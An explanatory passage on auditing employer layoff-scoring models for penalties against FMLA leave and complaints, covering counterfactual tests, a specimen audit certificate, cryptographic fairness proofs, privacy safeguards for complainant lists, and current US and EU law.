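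The two definitions also give different results for the slowest worker, who would have scored 5.5 without leave, below the cutoff of 6. Under the revised definition, leave did not cause her dismissal, because she would have lost her job without it whichever facts were held fixed. Under the earlier definition, it did, because leave would have made the difference if her daily output had been 1.5. Lawyers similarly disagree about whether something can contribute to a dismissal that was already certain.

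### Whether "had she not done it" has a clear meaning

All these tests compare what happened with a counterfactual, and some scholars argue that no suitable counterfactual exists for race. The statistician Paul Holland wrote in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes the resulting view that only things someone could change, at least in principle, have well-defined effects.

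Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that changing only a name or skin color in a test reduces race to its outward signs. She argues that institutions such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, and that race still shapes what a person's other characteristics mean to people. In her view, calling a decision discriminatory requires a moral judgment about it and an account of what the category is, and measuring the effect of a sign cannot replace either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal graphs, which they say rest on a mistaken theory of what sex is.

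Mossé and colleagues reply that a cause can be made up of more detailed facts. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson object because the object is red. Changing the object from red to blue necessarily changes its exact shade, but its redness still has an effect. Similarly, race could consist of many social facts and still affect how an employer treats someone. Mossé and colleagues accept that researchers must make a value judgment about which facts to change.

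Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that a comparison can let associated traits vary with race instead of holding everything else equal, as long as the researcher says so. In a campaign experiment, he found that Hispanic voters favored Hispanic candidates when associated traits varied, but found no preference when those traits stayed fixed. An auditor checking whether a model penalizes leave faces a similar choice between a flip test, which holds the worker's output and rating fixed, and the total effect, which lets both change with leave.

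The objection is much weaker for an act that happens at a particular time, such as filing a complaint. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, says that what matters is whether a fact can vary independently of a person's other properties. A worker's skills, history and past ratings on May 4 are the same whether or not she complains on May 5. An experimenter could even change how many employees complain by reminding a random selection of them how to do it. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Nassar*, describing complaints as "protected employee conduct" and contrasting them with personal traits.

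Weinberger also warns that a question can be unclear because it could refer to several different changes. "If she had not complained" could mean that she kept quiet, told only a colleague, or never suffered the harassment. Her ratings might differ in each case. Since the law protects the complaint, the natural comparison keeps the harassment and removes only her decision to report it.

That approach can give the wrong result for medical leave. Suppose the worker with a daily output of 1.0 was ill for the 30 days she took off. If she had worked through the illness and produced only 0.2 units a day, she would have logged 36 units and scored 5.8 with an honest rating. With the cutoff at 6, her employer could argue that she would have lost her job even without the leave. But Congress created the leave so that people would not have to work while seriously ill. A better comparison would use her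 usual output on the days she was well, as *Pagel* suggests for sales targets.

Leave after childbirth is harder still, because removing only the leave means the mother returns to work within days of giving birth, while removing the birth changes much else about her life. Some researchers avoid the equivalent problem with race by changing only what the decision-maker perceives. An auditor could similarly ask how the manager would have rated the mother if he had not known why she was away. This would isolate the effect of his resentment but would not capture the effect of the missed days, which would lower her logged output whatever he believed.

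## What a certificate would have to state and who could check it

After choosing a comparison and measuring an effect, an auditor has to put the result into words that workers, courts and regulators can rely on. Short statements are risky because they can mislead even when they are true. For example, "The score does not use leave" is true of the original layoff formula, even though people lost their jobs under it for taking leave.

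### A specimen for the repaired layoff score

Suppose the employer adopts the repaired formula, score = 3 × (logged output ÷ days worked) + rating, and again lays off everyone who scores below 6. It scores 1,000 employees, 50 of whom took 30 days of leave. The auditor cannot tell exactly how much resentful managers lowered the ratings, but she estimates that each leave-taker lost between 0.2 and 0.6 points. A truthful certificate would contain these entries:

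| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition certified | Missing workdays because of leave does not lower the score. |
| Model | Layoff score, version 2.0, as run on October 1, 2026. The auditor holds a copy of the code. |
| Protected activity | FMLA leave of 30 workdays in the third quarter. The audit did not cover complaints, union activity or requests for accommodation. |
| People | The 1,000 employees scored that day, including 50 who took leave. |
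| Forbidden routes | From leave to the score through missed days, and through the manager's rating. The employer's lawyers chose both, citing the FMLA's negative-factor rule. |
| Result for missed days | Passes, with no loss of points. |
| Result for ratings | Fails. Each leave-taker lost 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the largest loss not ruled out is 0.6. |
| Decisions affected | Four leave-takers scored at least 5.4 but below 6 and may have lost their jobs because of the lower ratings. One of them scored 5.85 and would have kept hers at any value in the range. |
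| Assumptions | Leave does not change daily output. Without leave, these employees' ratings would have changed as their colleagues' did. The work log is accurate. |
| Not tested | The extra risk of a low score by chance when the average covers 30 days instead of 60. |
| After the score | Department heads may spare people who score below 6. The audit did not examine their choices. |
| Expiry | When the employer changes the formula, inputs, cutoff or rating instructions, and no later than December 31, 2026. |

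The employer can truthfully certify that missed days do not lower the score, but not that the score treats leave-takers fairly. Whoever chooses which routes to forbid strongly influences the result. For example, if the employer's lawyers had treated ratings as a separate human judgment, the certificate would have had no failing entry.

A certificate would have to state the largest penalty the audit could not rule out, because a small audit can easily miss a real one. If the estimated penalty is zero with a margin of error of half a point either way, the managers may still be taking half a point off everyone who uses leave.

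Where possible, the auditor should also calculate what happens if an assumption is wrong. For example, if leave makes people 10 percent slower for the rest of the quarter, a worker who normally produces 1.0 a day loses 0.3 points through the route that passed.

### How a true certificate can mislead

Retraining can unintentionally make a certificate out of date. If the employer refits the formula and the weight on the rating rises from 1 to 2, the largest possible penalty doubles to 1.2 points. The certificate is still correct for version 2.0, but the employer no longer uses that version.

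The penalty can also grow while the software stays the same. Suppose one manager takes a point off the rating of anyone who takes leave, and the other managers are fair. If 5 of the 50 leave-takers work for him, the average penalty is 0.1 points. If 25 of next year's 50 leave-takers work for him, the average rises to 0.5.

Whether lower ratings change any decisions depends on the cutoff. Suppose an auditor tests a cutoff of 5 and truthfully reports that the lower ratings changed no decisions. If the employer then looks at the scores and raises the cutoff to 6, the worker who scored 5.85 loses her job. An employer that wants to get rid of a particular whistleblower could set the cutoff just above her score. The auditor should therefore insist that the employer fix the cutoff, or the number of layoffs, before anyone sees the scores.

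Managers can add a penalty even when the score is fair. Suppose 40 employees fall below a layoff cutoff, 10 of whom took leave. If managers spare 15 of the other 30 but only one leave-taker, they lay off 90 percent of the leave-takers and half of the others. Managers who approve every result, on the other hand, pass on any flaws in the score. Holland & Hart advise employers to check that reviewers understand how a ranking arose, know whether it accounts for protected absences, and have real authority to override it.

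The audited model may also differ from the one in use. A vendor might test its standard product before an employer adds its own instructions and data. Karvonen and Marks found that such additions can produce biases that a simpler test misses. A dishonest company could show the auditor one model and use another.

### What an outsider can see

An auditor with full access can read the code, trace every input to its source and rerun past decisions. This is the best way to check the certificate, but companies often refuse access because their models are trade secrets and the records contain personal information. If the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, everyone else has to trust her.

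An outsider with query access can only submit inputs and look at the results. That is enough for flip tests, but a company could recognize the test cases and treat them differently. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) add in *OATH* that a company can dismiss any bias found this way as an overlooked bug.

For checking mediators, access to personnel records matters more than access to the model. An outsider could submit a million queries to the layoff formula without learning that managers resent leave. To learn that, she would need the dates of leave, the work log and the ratings from before and after each leave.

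### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography can let an outsider check a calculation without seeing the model. The procedure combines a commitment, which fixes the model, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the model is true and reveals nothing else:

1. The employer computes a short string from the model and publishes it. The string does not reveal the model, and the employer cannot later pass off a different model as the one behind it.
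2. The auditor chooses test cases and a condition.
3. The employer runs the committed model on the cases and produces a proof that the results meet the condition.
4. The auditor checks the proof, usually within seconds.
5. When the employer later scores a worker, it can prove that the score came from the same model.

Many such proofs turn the calculation into polynomials, which lets the auditor catch a false calculation without repeating it. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can have the same value at no more than 10 points. If the auditor picks one point at random from a billion billion, a false polynomial has at most 10 chances in a billion billion of matching the true one there.

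*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), one of several systems for proving fairness, produces a certificate for one person at a time. The certificate guarantees that changing the sensitive fields would not change the decision for that person, or for anyone whose other inputs are within a stated distance of theirs. If the sensitive field recorded whether someone had filed a complaint, this would be a flip test that also covers similar people. Each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce on a set of German credit records, but the method has worked only on very small neural networks.

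*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups, using the model's weights and summary statistics about the groups. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. In the simplest case, a formula that only adds weighted inputs, the gap in average scores is the sum of each weight times the gap in that input. If leave-takers log 30 fewer units on average and have ratings 0.4 points lower, the gap under the original layoff formula is 0.05 × 30 + 0.4 = 1.9 points, which a flip test would miss. But the proof would not show that leave caused the gap.

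Franzese and colleagues also compare groups, but use the company's actual decisions. Each customer sends the auditor a sealed record of her inputs and result. The company later proves that the groups' approval rates are close enough, and the auditor checks that a random sample of decisions came from the committed model. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, this took an average of 9.7 seconds per decision.

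According to Zhang and colleagues, sampling reduces the number of decisions to check from a million to 7,600. Sampling works well for catching a company that often switches models, but if the company switches for a single whistleblower, the chance that the sample includes her is 0.8 percent. She would do better to ask for a proof of her own result. The method also makes approval rates similar by giving each group its own cutoff, so applying it to people who took leave would make decisions depend directly on their leave record.

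Proofs for language models have been much slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at close to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model processing one input of about 2,000 tokens. At that rate, proving a flip test on 3,000 résumés of that length, each in two versions, would take about two months on one processor. Proving is getting faster, and Xia and colleagues list a newer system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

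Other methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in about 6 milliseconds and reveals selected parts of it for checking. A full proof for the same model takes 388 seconds. The protocol assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values. Secure hardware can also attest to a calculation quickly, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

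A valid proof can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a company that knows the test cases in advance can build a model that behaves well only on those cases. One model in the paper was more than 99 percent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 percent accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes the paper reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. It recommends test data independent of the model and its training data, so an auditor should draw new cases after the company has committed to its model.

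Cryptography does not make a formula's inputs fair, so a proof that the original layoff formula ignores the leave record would not help the workers who lost their jobs.

### A proposal to commit to a causal graph

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, September 2026) proposes that lenders and employers commit to a causal graph as well as a model. Before using the model, they would publish a numbered version of the graph with each route marked as permitted or forbidden. They could not then wait for a complaint before declaring the route in question acceptable.

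For every decision, the company would sign a packet of evidence containing the inputs, the result, the estimated contribution of each route and a fingerprint of the graph. It would link the packets so that an auditor could detect later changes to them. The main measure is the "causal harm rate", the share of people who would receive a different decision if the protected fact had a different effect along the forbidden routes only.

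Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on 10,000 artificial credit applicants, modeled on summary data from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When they added direct discrimination by gender, the harm rate was 43.0 percent. When they left the arrow for that discrimination out of the graph, the rate fell to 1.2 percent, below their 5 percent limit. A company could therefore discriminate, publish an incomplete graph and sign accurate records showing that it had passed.

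Their test of proxy discrimination, which penalizes everyone over 55, is harder to interpret. Age does not depend on gender in the simulation, so it is unclear why the harm rate for gender rose to 38.6 percent. They also tested the method on German credit records, with sex as the protected fact. None of their tests involved a protected activity.

A certificate could instead cover several causal graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly resamples the data, searches for graphs that fit each sample and known facts, and reports a range of results. An auditor could report the worst result in that range, but this would not help if every graph omitted the same cause.

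### Keeping a list of people who complained

To measure a penalty for complaining, the auditor needs a list of who complained. A hostile manager could use the same list to retaliate. The danger is greatest for activities the employer does not already know about. Asking workers whether they support a union can break American labor law, and identifying people who used an anonymous hotline would defeat its purpose.

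Even average scores can reveal who complained. Suppose an audit reports that five complainers have an average score of 6.2, and a month later that six have an average of 6.0. The totals are 31 and 36. If the first five scores have not changed, the new complainer's score is 5.0, and a manager who knows her score can identify her.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the records away from anyone who makes decisions about the workers. FMLA regulations already require employers to keep medical records from leave requests in separate, confidential files. An outside auditor can replace names with codes, withhold results for small groups and delete the list when the audit ends. Withholding those results makes it harder to find a manager who punishes only a few people, so the auditor may have to report them confidentially to a court or regulator.

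The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as health information and union membership, to detect bias if no other data will do. The makers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Another safeguard is to split each sensitive record between a company and a regulator, as in an earlier scheme that Franzese and colleagues describe. Suppose 1 means that a worker belongs to a union and 0 means that the worker does not. For a member, the company might receive the random number 712 and the regulator 289. These add up to 1,001, and the last three digits, 001, give the record. For a nonmember, the numbers might be 405 and 595, which add up to 1,000 and give 000. Neither organization can read a record alone. To count the members, each adds up its own numbers, and they combine only the totals, 1,117 and 884.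 The result, 2,001, ends in 001, so they learn that there is one member but not who it is.

### What current law requires

None of the main laws on automated hiring and management requires a test for retaliation like the one in the specimen:

| Law | Status | Required audit or assessment | Does it cover protected activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | enforced since July 2023 | yearly independent audit of hiring and promotion tools | no, only sex, race and ethnicity |
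| California's employment rules | in force since October 2025 | none | the state bans retaliation separately |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | due to take effect January 1, 2027 | none | no specific rule |
| EU AI Act | high-risk rules delayed | mostly self-assessment by the system's maker | partly, through fundamental rights |

Under New York City's law, auditors calculate the rate at which a tool selects people from each group and divide it by the rate for the group selected most often. The law sets no passing score and does not cover layoffs. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

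The same calculation would be a poor test for retaliation. In the earlier example, complaining raised the risk of dismissal by 16 percentage points. Of those who complained, 66 percent kept their jobs, compared with 82 percent of the others. The ratio of the two is 0.805, just above the 0.8 threshold below which American agencies see a warning sign.

California's rules make clear that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decisions. They do not require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, which could help a worker reconstruct her score.

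A California bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from using automated systems to identify, predict or punish workers' use of their legal rights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and its author introduced another version, SB 947, in 2026.

Colorado has moved away from audits. Its 2024 AI law would have required risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A pending challenge by xAI could delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the start date also depends on the attorney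 general finishing the necessary rules, but the law's section on its start date has no such condition.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to explain an automated system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The worker can then ask for the system's version number and the kinds of data it used, and can correct factual errors. The worker can also have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Employers must keep compliance records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but workers keep their rights under other laws, and complying with this one is no defense to a retaliation claim.

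These rights would do little for the worker with a resentful manager. She can correct the number of days she worked but probably not her rating, because the right to correction does not extend to opinions or scores. The law also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so an employer that ran the layoff formula in one might not have to tell her anything.

The EU AI Act classifies most AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Their makers must test whether the systems could harm fundamental rights, which include freedom of association, so the tests should in principle cover union activity. But the act does not prescribe a test for retaliation. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, though Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the act.

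### When workers win the data but not a remedy

In *Data Laws at Work*, Dubal (2025) doubts that disclosure and self-assessment will protect workers. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to find out how the companies assigned work, set pay and dismissed people. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in the drivers' favor and rejected the companies' claims that the information was a trade secret.

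The drivers gained little from it. Ola listed factors such as cancellation history and a "fraud probability score" but did not explain how much each counted. The rules had already changed since the drivers first filed their claims. When Dubal wrote, Uber had still not provided adequate information and had instead paid a large penalty.

Dubal argues that data laws treat workers like consumers, who can leave a company they distrust. Workers depend on their employers for a living and may be afraid to ask for their data. Many systems also rate workers against one another. Leaked documents showed that Amazon dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom 25 percent. A worker who knew this rule still wouldn't know how fast to work, because the cutoff depends on everyone else's productivity.

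Dubal is also skeptical of assessments that companies carry out themselves. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps, requires an assessment every two years and restricts the use of data about personal beliefs. But she warns that companies could avoid these restrictions by sorting workers into groups instead of analyzing them individually, which could affect workers who organize. She wants regular public or third-party audits, a right for workers to sue, and a ban on automated systems setting wages or dismissing people.

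The argument is strongest for practices that are harmful but legal, such as paying each driver as little as he will accept. Retaliation is already illegal, so evidence of how a score works can support an existing claim. Dubal accepts that disclosure can help enforce existing rights such as the minimum wage, and some drivers got their jobs back after asking for their data. The audit that the Meta plaintiffs requested would recompute their scores, which is more than the drivers received, but the plaintiffs would have to seek it in arbitration.
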